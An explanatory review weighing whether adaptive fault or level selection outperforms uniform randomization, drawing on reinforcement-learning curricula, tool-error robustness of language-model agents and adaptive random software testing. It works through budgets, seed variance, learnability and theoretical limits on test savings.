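# Does adaptive fault selection beat uniform fault randomization? The evidence

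## What is being compared, and what would count as better

Fault injection means deliberately imposing bad conditions on a system, either to find out whether it copes or to train it to cope. A *fault* here is any imposed condition that may make the system fail, such as a broken joint in a robot, an error from a software tool or a stretch of hard terrain. Software engineers use the word for a defect inside the program, as Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*; in their field, the imposed condition corresponds to a test input. In either field, the simplest way to choose conditions is to draw them at random, all equally likely. An adaptive policy instead chooses the next conditions based on how the system has done so far, and the question is whether its results justify the extra effort.

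Suppose developers have listed 1,000 tool errors that an AI agent might meet. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, for example to book flights or answer support tickets. The list might include the four kinds of error that Kraishan (2026) injected in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*: a call times out, a tool disappears, a parameter is renamed so that the old call fails, or a tool returns a value that looks right but is wrong. One team trains the agent on errors drawn at random from the whole list. Another team tracks which errors the agent currently handles badly and trains it on more of those. Both teams have the same computers for the same month. The question is which team's agent is better at the end.

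The full list, with the type, severity and timing of every error, is the *fault space*. Two teams can both report drawing uniformly from it and still expose their agents to quite different conditions. An error in a tool that the agent never calls does nothing. Kraishan applied missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults to tools that each task's reference solution uses, but these faults still took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies the chance of a fault to each tool call, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. At a chance of 0.2 per call, a task with three calls has a 49% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten calls has an 89% chance.

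Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) defines as the study of how an agent can interact with its environment to learn a policy that maximizes expected reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. A *rollout* is one run through a task from start to finish. The learning algorithm collects a batch of rollouts, works out which actions led to reward, and adjusts the policy slightly. Each adjustment is a *policy update*. A *level* is one concrete training environment, such as a maze with its walls in particular places. For a walking robot, a level is a terrain, and choosing a level is equivalent to choosing a fault.

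### Four treatments

The story of the two teams suggests a contest between two methods. There are really four.

*Uniform randomization* draws every fault with equal probability from a fixed range, regardless of how the system performs. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it domain randomization, or DR. *Tuned randomization* also draws at random from a fixed distribution, but someone has chosen the range or the mix of difficulties carefully. A *fixed curriculum* presents faults in an order decided beforehand, usually from easy to hard. *Adaptive selection*, the only one of the four that uses feedback during the run, chooses the next faults based on the results of earlier ones. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for instance, stresses language-model agents with tool errors drawn at random from a preset profile. The profile doesn't change with the agent's results, so this is randomization, and whether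 it counts as tuned depends on how carefully the preset was chosen.

Unlike uniform randomization, an adaptive method uses feedback, and it also trains on a different mix of faults. If it performs better, either difference could be the reason.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, separated the effect of feedback from the effect of the mix of terrain difficulties by training simulated four-legged robots under fourteen treatments. On the Go1 robot, uniform randomization over the full range of terrains produced policies that succeeded on 34.9% of random test terrains at a quarter of full difficulty. An adaptive curriculum, which moves the robot to harder ground when it succeeds and to easier ground when it falls well short, reached 62.3%. Without feedback, shrinking every random training terrain to a tenth of its difficulty reached 61.6%, and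 giving each terrain a random difficulty reached 61.2%. For this robot and this test, nearly all of the curriculum's 27-point gain over uniform randomization therefore came from the mix of difficulties. Comparing only the first two treatments would have made the gain look like an effect of feedback.

The same logic applies to fixed curricula, since an easy-to-hard order might bring the benefit credited to an adaptive method. But for language models learning deductive reasoning, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that this order had no consistent advantage over ordinary random sampling at a fixed training budget.

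Tuned randomization also depends on feedback. Someone has to find out that easy terrain works, usually by running several versions and looking at the results, and a range that suits one robot may not suit the next. An adaptive method that performs only as well as the tuned range may still save the work of finding it, but a comparison can show that advantage only by counting the tuning runs.

### Finding failures and training against them

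Testers use faults to find out where or how often a finished system breaks, while trainers use them to make a system break less. People often cite results about one aim to support claims about the other, but there are several reasons to be wary of this.

Some faults make a task impossible under any policy. If the only payment tool is permanently unavailable, no agent can complete the purchase. Finding such a fault is useful in testing because it exposes a design flaw, but training on it is mostly wasted effort. Every rollout earns zero reward, so the learning algorithm has no successes to learn from. Methods that look for the levels where the agent does worst often generate unsolvable ones, as Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) point out in *No Regrets*. Their method trains on levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, a property they call learnability.

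A tester's records also stay valid because the system under test does not change between tests. In training, the agent does change, so an error it failed on last week may be one it now handles every time. An adaptive method therefore has to keep collecting new results or act on old ones.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. Easy terrain was excellent for training Go1 but would be a terrible place to look for falls. A training method can therefore outperform another for reasons unrelated to finding weaknesses.

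The tester's two goals, finding failures and estimating how often the system fails, can conflict. A search that favors tests likely to fail will find more failures, but the share of its tests that fail no longer estimates the failure rate under uniform draws, unless the tester corrects for how the search chose the tests. Many failures may also come from only a few distinct defects, which Huang and colleagues report as a criticism of simply counting failures.

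### Measures

Suppose the agent always fails on 20 of the 1,000 tool errors and always handles the rest. Its *failure rate*, the probability that one uniformly drawn test makes it fail, is 0.02. The *F-measure* is the expected number of tests up to and including the first failure. For random draws with replacement, it is one divided by the failure rate, here 50. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) divides a method's F-measure by that theoretical figure to get its F-ratio, so a method that needs 30 tests on average has an F-ratio of 0.6. An F-ratio below 1 means the method needs fewer tests on average than random testing. The number of tests needed varies widely around the average, and 50 random tests still have a 36% chance of finding no failure.

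The usual measure for training is *mean success* over randomly drawn faults. One agent might always recover from 900 of 1,000 errors, half the time from another 50, and one time in ten from the last 50, giving a mean success of 93%. A second agent might recover 88% of the time from every error. The first has the higher mean, but most people would rather deploy the second. Conditional value at risk (*CVaR*) is the average success rate on the worst few per cent of faults. At 5%, it is 10% for the first agent and 88% for the second.

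Estimating CVaR by running a policy a few times on each level and averaging the lowest scores gives too low a figure, because some levels score low by chance alone. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 levels on which a policy's true success rate is 0.5, with four runs on each. By chance, about one level in sixteen scores zero and a quarter score 0.25, so the lowest-scoring quarter averages 0.19 instead of 0.5. Picking the worst levels on one set of runs and scoring them on another avoids this bias. Rutherford and colleagues do this with 10,000 levels, all of them solvable, so that impossible levels do not lower the figure.

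*Held-out success* is the agent's success rate on kinds of conditions it never trained on. If an agent trains only on timeouts and renamed parameters, then recovers from 93% of those and 60% of silently wrong values, its held-out success is 60%. Kraishan's results give good reason to expect such gaps for tool errors. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value.

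Last, *regret* is the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's own. If the best possible policy would recover from an error 90% of the time and the agent recovers 60% of the time, the regret is 0.3. If no policy can recover from an error, the regret is zero, however often the agent fails. This makes regret attractive as a guide to training, because a plain failure count would rank the impossible errors highest. But calculating regret requires knowing what the best policy would achieve, which nobody knows outside the simplest tasks, so practical methods rely on estimates.

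### What each side may spend

An adaptive method has to learn which faults are worth choosing, usually by running the system on candidate faults. These runs may only score the faults without training anything, so "equal budgets" can mean several things, depending on how the runs are counted.

The loosest convention gives both methods the same number of policy updates and doesn't count rollouts used for scoring. In *JaxUED*, a software library for automatic level selection, Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) instead fix the number of environment steps, where a step is one action and its consequence. They note that earlier code for one method with two learning agents counted only one agent's steps.

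Counting scoring steps toward the budget can leave a method with fewer steps for training. In the robot benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues, methods that keep a store of scored levels used a fifth to a quarter of their steps on scoring, and one of them had 786 million of its billion steps left for training. The budget did not count the second agent's steps in the two-agent methods, which took 1.8 to 1.9 times as long in wall-clock time.

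The comparison changes again when measured in running time. In a robot-navigation task, the published settings of Rutherford and colleagues use 10 million scoring steps for every 6.6 million training steps, for a total of about two and a half times the steps of uniform randomization. Yet a run took only slightly longer, at 45 minutes 45 seconds against 41 minutes 33 seconds for uniform randomization, because scoring needs no learning computations and their hardware runs thousands of levels in parallel. On a physical robot, where every rollout takes real time and wears out joints, the same ratio would make the method impractical.

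For language models, generating rollouts takes most of the compute. One popular method, dynamic sampling, has the model attempt a large pool of problems, discards those whose results carry no useful signal, and repeats until the training batch is full. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that if the method keeps one problem in four, it generates four batches of rollouts to train on one. Dynamic sampling may therefore look excellent in a comparison per update, which leaves out the discarded rollouts. Selecting problems by predicting their difficulty avoids most of these extra rollouts. In *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026), such a method roughly matched dynamic sampling on mathematics problems with 71% fewer rollouts. Its advantage over uniform sampling with the same number of rollouts was at most 2.94% in test accuracy.

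In software testing, a method that needs fewer tests to find the first failure can still take longer to find it. If each test takes one second, random testing with an F-measure of 50 (an average of 50 tests to find the first failure) takes about 50 seconds. An adaptive method that needs only 30 tests but spends an extra second choosing each one takes 60 seconds. Huang and colleagues call this total time the F-time. Of the 131 experimental studies in their survey, 73% reported the F-measure and about 8% reported the F-time.

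A sensible budget counts whatever is scarce in the intended use, so the right choice varies between uses. A study that reports results under two or three budgets lets readers with different constraints judge for themselves.

### How a false winner comes about

Two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can perform very differently if they start from different random numbers, known as seeds. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The two groups differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), so a researcher comparing two methods this way could publish a difference caused only by seeds as an improvement.

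Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why a handful of runs can mislead. They ran each task 100 times and found that results often form two separate clusters or have a long tail on one side. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of a standard algorithm's runs failed. If two teams each ran that algorithm five times, the probability that their counts of failed runs would differ by two or more is about 30%. That would be a gap of at least 40 percentage points in success rate between two identical methods.

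Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* and found that three to ten runs were still the norm. They estimated that reliably comparing median scores on one set of Atari games takes 50 to 100 runs. Because few groups can do that many, they recommend reporting intervals instead of single figures, and averaging the middle half of the scores, which gives a stable result with fewer runs.

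Noise can also hide a difference. On one robot in the benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues, a method averaging 90.2% was significantly below the best, but one averaging 70.3% was not, because its five runs varied too much for the test to distinguish it from the best. Finding no significant difference with five seeds is therefore weak evidence that two methods perform equally well.

Tests of a finished agent need a similar check, using runs without faults. Kraishan found that two such runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Without that figure, a tester could easily blame timeouts for failures caused by ordinary variation.

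Running more seeds does not fix an untuned baseline, which will lose consistently across them. Henderson and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on a simulated running task and changed only the size of its network, and the average score fell from 2,201 to −1,180. A new method compared with the second version would look like a breakthrough. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example from a small lunar-landing game and warns against untuned baselines.

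Uniform randomization requires tuning both the learning algorithm and the range of faults, and it is easy to forget one. Rutherford and colleagues tuned their learning algorithm to do well under uniform randomization and then used the same settings for every method, which if anything favours the baseline. However, tuning the algorithm does not tune the range of faults, and the range was what mattered on Go1.

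A comparison should also report how much tuning each method received. Rutherford and colleagues, for example, list 60 tuning runs for their own method, 90 for one rival and 270 for another. It should also report which seeds were used for tuning and which for the final test. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) observes that papers rarely do this. If the same seeds were used for both, the chosen settings may have scored well through luck on those seeds, and the side that tried more settings had more chances to be lucky.

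## What mathematics says about when feedback can help

Arithmetic alone determines some of what adaptive selection can gain, and the answer differs between testing and training. A tester wants to find a failure quickly, and adaptive selection can't speed this up much without information about where the failures are. A trainer wants rollouts that improve the agent. For this aim, adaptive selection can save most of the rollout budget or waste part of it, depending mainly on the share of faults the agent can currently learn from.

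### Waiting for the first failure

Suppose each test draws a fault independently and makes the system fail with probability θ, the failure rate. Let E be the F-measure, the average number of tests up to and including the first failure. The tester runs one test and, if it passes, which happens with probability 1 − θ, can expect to run E more. So E = 1 + (1 − θ)E, which gives E = 1/θ. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − θ)^n, so the chance of at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

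In the earlier example, with a failure rate of 0.02 and an average wait of 50 tests, half of all searches end within 35 tests and one in twenty takes more than 148. Chen, Kuo and Merkel (2004) point out in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that the number of tests follows a geometric distribution. Its standard deviation is almost as large as its mean, so estimating the average wait to within 5% takes about 1,500 complete searches.

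The formula assumes that the tester may draw the same fault twice. With a finite list, the tester can avoid repeats by shuffling the list and working through it. If m of the N faults cause failures, the average wait is then (N + 1)/(m + 1) tests. When 20 of 1,000 faults cause failures, this is 47.7 tests, hardly better than 50. When only one does, it is 500.5 instead of 1,000, so shuffling halves the wait without any feedback. If a study's random baseline can repeat tests but its adaptive method never does, some of the adaptive method's measured advantage may come from avoiding repeats rather than from feedback.

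### A ceiling on the saving

Half is also about the most that anyone can save without knowing where the failures lie. Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, studied the case where the failing inputs form one connected region. Their tester knows the region's size, shape and orientation, which is more than testers usually know, but doesn't know its location and so treats every location as equally likely.

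The best strategy is then to lay out the tests in a regular grid and run them in any order. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) restates the result that even this strategy has an F-measure at least half that of random testing with replacement. The same limit holds for several connected regions.

The half comes from a counting argument. A passed test rules out only the locations of the failure region that would have included it, which are a share θ of all locations if we ignore the edges of the space. So n tests rule out at most a share nθ, and the chance that none of them has failed is at least 1 − nθ. The average number of tests needed to reach the first failure is the sum of these chances over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Adding up the lower bounds until they reach zero puts that average at no less than (1/θ + 1)/2, or 25.5 tests at a failure rate of 0.02.

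The same count shows that spacing tests well helps little when there are few tests. With 10 tests, perfect spacing finds the failure at most 20% of the time, compared with 18% for random draws. With 50 tests, the figures are 100% and 64%. Spacing a few thousand tests well would barely improve the chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure.

Feedback plays almost no part in this. Until the first failure every result is a pass, so a tester who sees only pass or fail could have written down the whole sequence of tests in advance. The same limit applies to adaptive random testing, which places each new test far from those already run.

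Test results are more useful for choosing the next test when they include more than pass or fail. A car that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres has passed the test, but a tester who records the distance knows where to look next. A first failure can also hint at where others are. Knowledge from outside the tests helps too. If all 20 errors that make the agent fail involve payment tools, and payment tools account for 100 of the 1,000 errors, a tester who knows this can draw only from those 100 and find a failure after 5 tests on average instead of 50. Chen and Merkel's limit does not apply here because the tester knows something about where the failures are.

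### The price of choosing a test

If selection saves at most half the tests needed to find the first failure, it is slower than random testing whenever choosing and running a test takes more than twice as long as running a random one. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out similar thresholds for testers who want to find many errors or check a given share of all possible inputs.

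The model divides the inputs into k groups. Within a group, either every input reveals the same error or every input passes. A random tester takes one unit of time per test and often picks an input from a group it has already tried. A systematic tester takes c units per test but picks a new group every time, in random order. The systematic tester is idealized, since real tools don't know the groups in advance.

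Suppose 15 of 1,000 equally large groups contain errors, and a random test takes one unit of time while a systematic test takes two. After 800 units, the systematic tester has found 6 errors on average and the random tester about 8. The random tester then finds new errors more slowly because more of its tests repeat groups it has already tested. By 1,600 units both have found about 12 on average, and after that the systematic tester leads.

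With many groups of equal size, random testing covers a share x of the inputs faster once c exceeds −ln(1 − x)/x, which is 2.6 for 90% coverage and 4.65 for 99%. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an asymptotic upper limit on this threshold of 1/(ex(1 − x)), which is 4.1 at 90% and 37 at 99%. The limit is loose. In their simulations with four spreads of group sizes, the actual threshold at 99% never went above 7.

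No such general figure exists for finding errors within a time limit, because the threshold depends on how rare the errors are. In one simulation with a few huge groups and mostly tiny ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many. Slow selection can therefore be worthwhile when errors are very rare, provided it reaches new groups.

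Böhme and Paul argue that real tools must take less time per test than these thresholds suggest, because they miss some groups and repeat others. This is right for tools that choose among untried groups at random. But a method with good information about which groups contain errors could beat even the idealized tester, and could justify taking more time per test. The analysis also assumes that an input that fails once will always fail. Kraishan's repeated runs of the same task show that this assumption does not hold for language-model agents.

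The time spent choosing a fault matters more when tests are short. If an agent needs five minutes for a task and choosing the fault takes one second, c is barely above 1. If a test takes 10 milliseconds and choosing it takes another 50, c is 6, and random testing will usually do better unless the errors are rare. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend adaptive random testing when generating a test takes considerably less time than setting it up and running it.

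Böhme and Paul recommend beginning with random tests and switching to systematic ones when the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. With equal groups and c = 2, the switch comes after half the groups have been found. In simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, and usually beat both. The only feedback it uses is how fast the search is finding new groups, which takes almost no effort to collect.

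### Faults late in a long run

A fault has no effect if the run ends before the fault occurs. Suppose a fault is scheduled for step 40, and a run survives each step with probability 0.97. The run reaches the fault with probability 0.97^40, or about 30%. If 2% of such faults would cause a failure when reached, the fault causes a failure in only about 0.6% of tests, and the average number of tests needed to see one rises from 50 to about 170. For faults at step 100, the average is more than 1,000.

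Drawing the timing uniformly therefore doesn't expose the system to all timings equally. If strike times are spread evenly over steps 1 to 100 and the agent has a 0.97 chance of surviving each step, it survives long enough to meet about 31% of the faults, and half of those occur within the first 21 steps or so. The mix of faults it meets also shifts during training, even though the distribution of strike times stays the same. When the agent's chance of surviving a step rises from 0.97 to 0.99, its chance of reaching step 40 rises from 30% to 67%. Uniform randomization thus acts as a kind of curriculum, because the agent meets more late faults as it improves.

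An adaptive method needs to record whether each run reached its fault. Otherwise it will attribute crashes to late faults that had not yet been injected. A tester can also start runs from a state saved just before step 40, so that every test reaches the fault. This raises the effective rate more than threefold, again without feedback, although the saved states come only from runs that reached that point.

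### When a group of rollouts teaches nothing

In training, a rollout is useful to the extent that it improves the agent. A common way to train language models is to run the same problem several times and score each rollout by its reward (for example, 1 for success and 0 for failure) minus the group's average reward. The update then makes the actions in rollouts with positive scores more likely and those in rollouts with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the size of the score.

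If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a group of eight rollouts with two successes has an average of 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every result equals the average and every score is zero. Since the score multiplies each rollout's contribution, such a group contributes nothing.

Let p be the agent's success rate on a fault and G the number of rollouts in a group. If the rollouts are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that chance is 99% at a success rate of 0.5, 57% at 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% at 0.01 or 0.99. An agent that survives a fault once in a hundred attempts therefore gets no signal from about 92% of groups.

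For groups of two, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p). The quantity p(1 − p), called learnability, also appears in theory that does not involve groups.

### Where learnability comes from

*Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives it for a very simple learner. For example, an agent might face one tool error with two possible responses. The good response recovers from the error with probability p*, and the bad one never does. The agent chooses the good response with probability q, so its success rate is p = q × p*.

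The agent learns with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that changes the policy only after a reward. After a success, it raises the agent's preference for the good response by η(1 − q) and lowers its preference for the bad response by the same amount, where η is the learning rate. Together, the two preferences move 2η(1 − q) towards their target. Because success has probability p, the expected progress is 2ηp(1 − q), or 2ηp(1 − p/p*). If perfect recovery is possible (p* = 1), this becomes 2ηp(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

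The two factors mean that an agent learns little if it almost never succeeds, because it gets almost no rewards to learn from, or if it almost always succeeds, because each reward barely changes what it does.

Progress here means the distance the preferences move. Converting that distance to a gain in success rate introduces a second factor of p(1 − p) when p* = 1, which narrows the peak but leaves it at 0.5. A fault with a success rate of 0.1 offers 36% of the greatest possible progress in preferences, but only 13% of the greatest possible gain in success rate.

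The derivation also assumes that perfect recovery is possible. Suppose a server ignores half of all requests whatever the agent does. The agent's success rate p is 0.5, so learnability, p(1 − p), is at its maximum even though the agent has nothing left to learn. The full formula gives zero because p equals p*, the best achievable success rate, but using it requires knowing p*. Scoring against the group average has the same weakness, because groups on this fault nearly always contain both successes and failures, and the updates they produce are noise.

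Another assumption is that practice on one fault has no effect on any other. Real agents use one network for everything, so practice on one fault can help or hurt performance on others. In experiments by Gilewicz and colleagues, practice on easy terrain prepared the Go1 robot for harder terrain, a kind of benefit that p(1 − p) leaves out. Because p(1 − p) estimates only the immediate gain on the fault being practised, it is a reasonable guide but may not give the best order for a whole training run.

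### When screening pays for itself

Even a perfect measure of a fault's usefulness takes rollouts to apply. Suppose training uses groups of eight rollouts, and the agent has a success rate of 0.5 on a share s of faults. It learns nothing from the rest because it always succeeds or always fails on them. Under uniform randomization, only a share s of the groups use informative faults, so it takes 8/s rollouts on average to get one such group.

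An adaptive method first screens each candidate with four extra rollouts and keeps it if the results are mixed. An informative fault passes this screen with probability 7/8, since four rollouts with even odds of success all agree one time in eight. Finding one fault therefore takes 4/(0.875s), or 4.57/s, rollouts on average. If the method uses the fault for R groups, each group takes 8 + 4.57/(sR) rollouts, including screening. This is less than 8/s when R exceeds about 0.57/(1 − s).

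| Share of informative faults | Uniform: rollouts per informative group | Adaptive, each fault used once | Adaptive, each fault used 10 times | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 17.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 160 | 99.4 | 17.1 | 0.6 |

When 80% of faults are informative, adaptive selection has to use each one at least three times to need fewer rollouts than uniform randomization. Even perfect selection that required no rollouts of its own would save only 20%. When 5% are informative, a single use is enough, and ten uses reduce the rollouts needed to about a ninth. The share of informative faults therefore matters far more than the details of the selection method. Estimating that share before building anything takes little compute, since it only requires running the agent a few times on a random sample of faults.

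If screening also trains the agent, the four screening rollouts can serve as half of the first group, so a fault that passes needs only four more. Screening is then worthwhile even for a fault used only once, provided the informative share is below about 0.86. A method can also rely entirely on the results of ordinary training rollouts, as the terrain curriculum of Gilewicz and colleagues does. Selection then needs no extra rollouts, but there is no new information about faults that haven't been used recently.

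Learning limits how often a fault can usefully be reused, since a fault the agent has mastered is no longer informative. Suppose that after each use an informative fault has a one-in-five chance of becoming uninformative, while the share s of informative faults in the whole space stays the same because other faults become informative. At s = 0.8, the adaptive method now does worse than uniform randomization however often it reuses each fault. Its best plan, using each fault twice, takes 12.1 rollouts per informative group, against 10 for uniform randomization. The adaptive method still does better at s = 0.5, with 13.6 rollouts against 16, and at s = 0.05, with 37 against 160. Faster learning makes the stored results go out of date sooner, so screening has to take fewer rollouts or informative faults have to be rarer for selection to help.

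The default settings of Rutherford and colleagues' method illustrate these quantities. The method screens 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, stores the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains for 50 updates before screening again. Each update uses 128 stored levels and 128 new random ones, so a stored level gets about 6.4 uses on average. In robot navigation, each use lasts 512 steps, and screening adds about 1,560 steps per use. A stored level therefore takes about four times as many steps per use as a random one, and the agent has to learn about four times as much from it to break even on steps. The requirement is much lower when measured in running time.

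### Training against an adversary

Researchers call methods that automatically choose or generate levels for an agent *unsupervised environment design*, or UED. Much of its theory treats training as a game between the agent and an adversary. The adversary picks the levels, and its payoff is the agent's regret.

The main guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. At equilibrium, the agent has a minimax-regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a lower worst-case regret (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024, *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*).

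To prove this, let V be the average regret at equilibrium. If the agent's regret on some level were above V, the adversary would gain by switching to that level, so the agent's regret is at most V on every level. If some other policy had regret below V on every level, the agent would gain by switching to it, so every policy has regret of V or more on at least one level.

Uniform randomization can't guarantee this. A fault that makes up one draw in a thousand can lower mean success by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an agent trained to maximize mean success may never learn to handle it. If V is 0.1 in units of success rate, the minimax-regret agent is within 10 percentage points of the best possible policy on every fault, however rare. But the guarantee covers only the worst case and doesn't imply higher mean success or faster training.

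The guarantee can also be weak. Beukman and colleagues describe T-shaped mazes in which the goal is at one of two ends and the agent cannot see which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong end gives −1. The best an agent can do is guess, which leaves a regret of 1 on both versions. Ordinary mazes in the same collection give a reward of 0.9, so regret on them is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps presenting T-mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn, and an agent that never solves an ordinary maze still satisfies the guarantee. Beukman and colleagues propose playing the game again on the remaining levels while holding the agent's behaviour on the earlier ones fixed.

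The guarantee assumes that the adversary knows the exact regret and that the game reaches equilibrium. In practice, the common estimates of regret track the agent's success rate instead. No known result ensures that the game will reach equilibrium when the agent and the level generator are both neural networks.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, address the problem of equilibrium by simplifying the adversary, which only assigns a probability to each level on a fixed, finite list. It gets a bonus, weighted by α, for spreading the probability widely. For any given agent, the adversary then has a single best choice, which is to give a level with score s a probability proportional to exp(s/α), aside from a small minimum probability for every level. If the score is regret and two levels have regrets of 0.3 and 0.1, the adversary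 picks the higher-regret level 7.4 times as often at α = 0.1, but only 1.2 times as often at α = 1. As α grows, the method approaches uniform randomization.

Training against this adversary provably reaches, at some point, a policy that small changes can hardly improve, as measured by its score against the adversary's best reply. The proof requires bounded rewards, episodes of limited length, and a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters and gives every action some minimum probability. It also requires large enough batches of rollouts and an agent that learns much more slowly than the adversary.

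This guarantee is weaker than the equilibrium guarantee in two ways. The policy may be only locally good, so a very different one could have lower worst-case regret. It may also occur anywhere in the run, so the theorem may not cover the final policy. The guarantee can also require an enormous number of updates. Doubling the precision can multiply that number by 16, and doubling the maximum episode length can multiply it by about 64. Each adversary update needs a score for every fault on the list, so a list of 1,000 faults needs at least 1,000 rollouts per update. The theorem does not show whether the method beats uniform randomization on the same budget.

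Exact scores are also still necessary. The theorem covers games in which the adversary gains exactly what the agent loses. The score can therefore be regret, which is rarely known exactly, or low return, which favours impossible faults. Learnability avoids both problems, but the theorem does not cover it, because an agent that improves from a success rate of 0.1 to 0.5 raises the adversary's payoff as well as its own. The version that Monette and colleagues use in most of their experiments also replaces levels on the list during training, which the theorem does not allow. Their largest improvement over earlier methods, on the XLand-Minigrid grid-world tasks, appeared only when they used learnability as the score.

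## Adaptive random testing against pure random testing of software

Adaptive random testing places each new test far from the tests already run. Huang and colleagues counted 140 papers on it published between 2001 and 2017. In the early experiments, it usually needed 30 to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure, close to the most that spacing alone can save. Whether it also saves time depends on how long each test takes, and it has done very badly on fast programs.

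### Why spread the tests out

Adaptive random testing assumes that inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) give the example of a program that takes two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 10, and checks whether x + y is greater than 3 when it should check whether it is greater than 4. The program fails only when x + y is above 3 and at most 4, a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the possible inputs. If a test at (2.2, 2.2) passes, a test at (2.1, 2.1) will probably pass too, so the tester would learn more from trying an input farther away.

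*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) lists half a dozen studies that found such clusters in other programs. One examined control software for nuclear reactors. Almost every defect in that software caused failures in a single connected region, according to the 2009 overview by Chen and colleagues.

Failing inputs don't always cluster. The same review describes a program that subtracts two whole numbers instead of adding them whenever both are multiples of 4. About one input in sixteen fails, but these inputs are spread evenly over the input space, each surrounded by inputs that pass. A pass at (8, 9) is no reason to avoid testing (8, 8), so spacing the tests apart has no obvious advantage.

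### The algorithm

Most studies use fixed-size-candidate-set testing, an algorithm from Chen, Leung and Mak. The first test is random. For each later test, the algorithm draws a fixed number of random candidates, usually ten, and measures the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already run. It runs the candidate with the largest distance and discards the others.

Suppose the inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and tests at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.8) have both passed. With three candidates, the next step might look like this:

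| Candidate | Distance to (0.2, 0.2) | Distance to (0.7, 0.8) | Distance to nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The algorithm runs the test at (0.9, 0.1), in the empty corner. If the test passes, the algorithm draws three new candidates and compares each with all three tests run so far.

The number of distance computations grows roughly with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates per test, choosing the second test takes 10 computations, the third takes 20 and the hundredth takes 990, so n tests take 5n(n − 1), or about 5n². That is about 1.25 million computations for 500 tests and 1.25 trillion for 500,000. A computer that handles a hundred million per second would need about a hundredth of a second for 500 tests and three and a half hours for 500,000.

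### Savings on programs with seeded errors

Chen, Leung and Mak tried the algorithm on twelve published numerical programs of 30 to 200 statements. They inserted between three and nine errors into each, for example by replacing an operator or a constant. They ran both methods 3,000 times per program, enough to estimate the average number of tests to within about 4%.

| Program | Number of inputs | Failure rate | Tests to first failure, random | Tests to first failure, adaptive | Saving |
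|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airy | 1 | 0.00072 | 1,381 | 799 | 42% |
| bessj0 | 1 | 0.00137 | 734 | 424 | 42% |
| erfcc | 1 | 0.00057 | 1,804 | 1,005 | 44% |
| probks | 1 | 0.00039 | 2,635 | 1,443 | 45% |
| tanh | 1 | 0.00182 | 558 | 307 | 45% |
| bessj | 2 | 0.00130 | 802 | 467 | 42% |
| gammq | 2 | 0.00083 | 1,220 | 1,081 | 11% |
| sncndn | 2 | 0.00162 | 636 | 629 | 1% |
| golden | 3 | 0.00055 | 1,861 | 1,830 | 2% |
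| plgndr | 3 | 0.00037 | 2,742 | 1,807 | 34% |
| cel | 4 | 0.00033 | 3,065 | 1,608 | 48% |
| el2 | 4 | 0.00069 | 1,431 | 686 | 52% |

The saving is at least a third on nine of the programs, but on sncndn and golden it is too small to distinguish from chance. The saving on el2 is slightly above the theoretical maximum of 50%, but the excess is within sampling error. Other ways of spreading tests, such as forbidding new tests within a certain distance of old ones, also save at most about 50%, according to the overview by Chen and colleagues.

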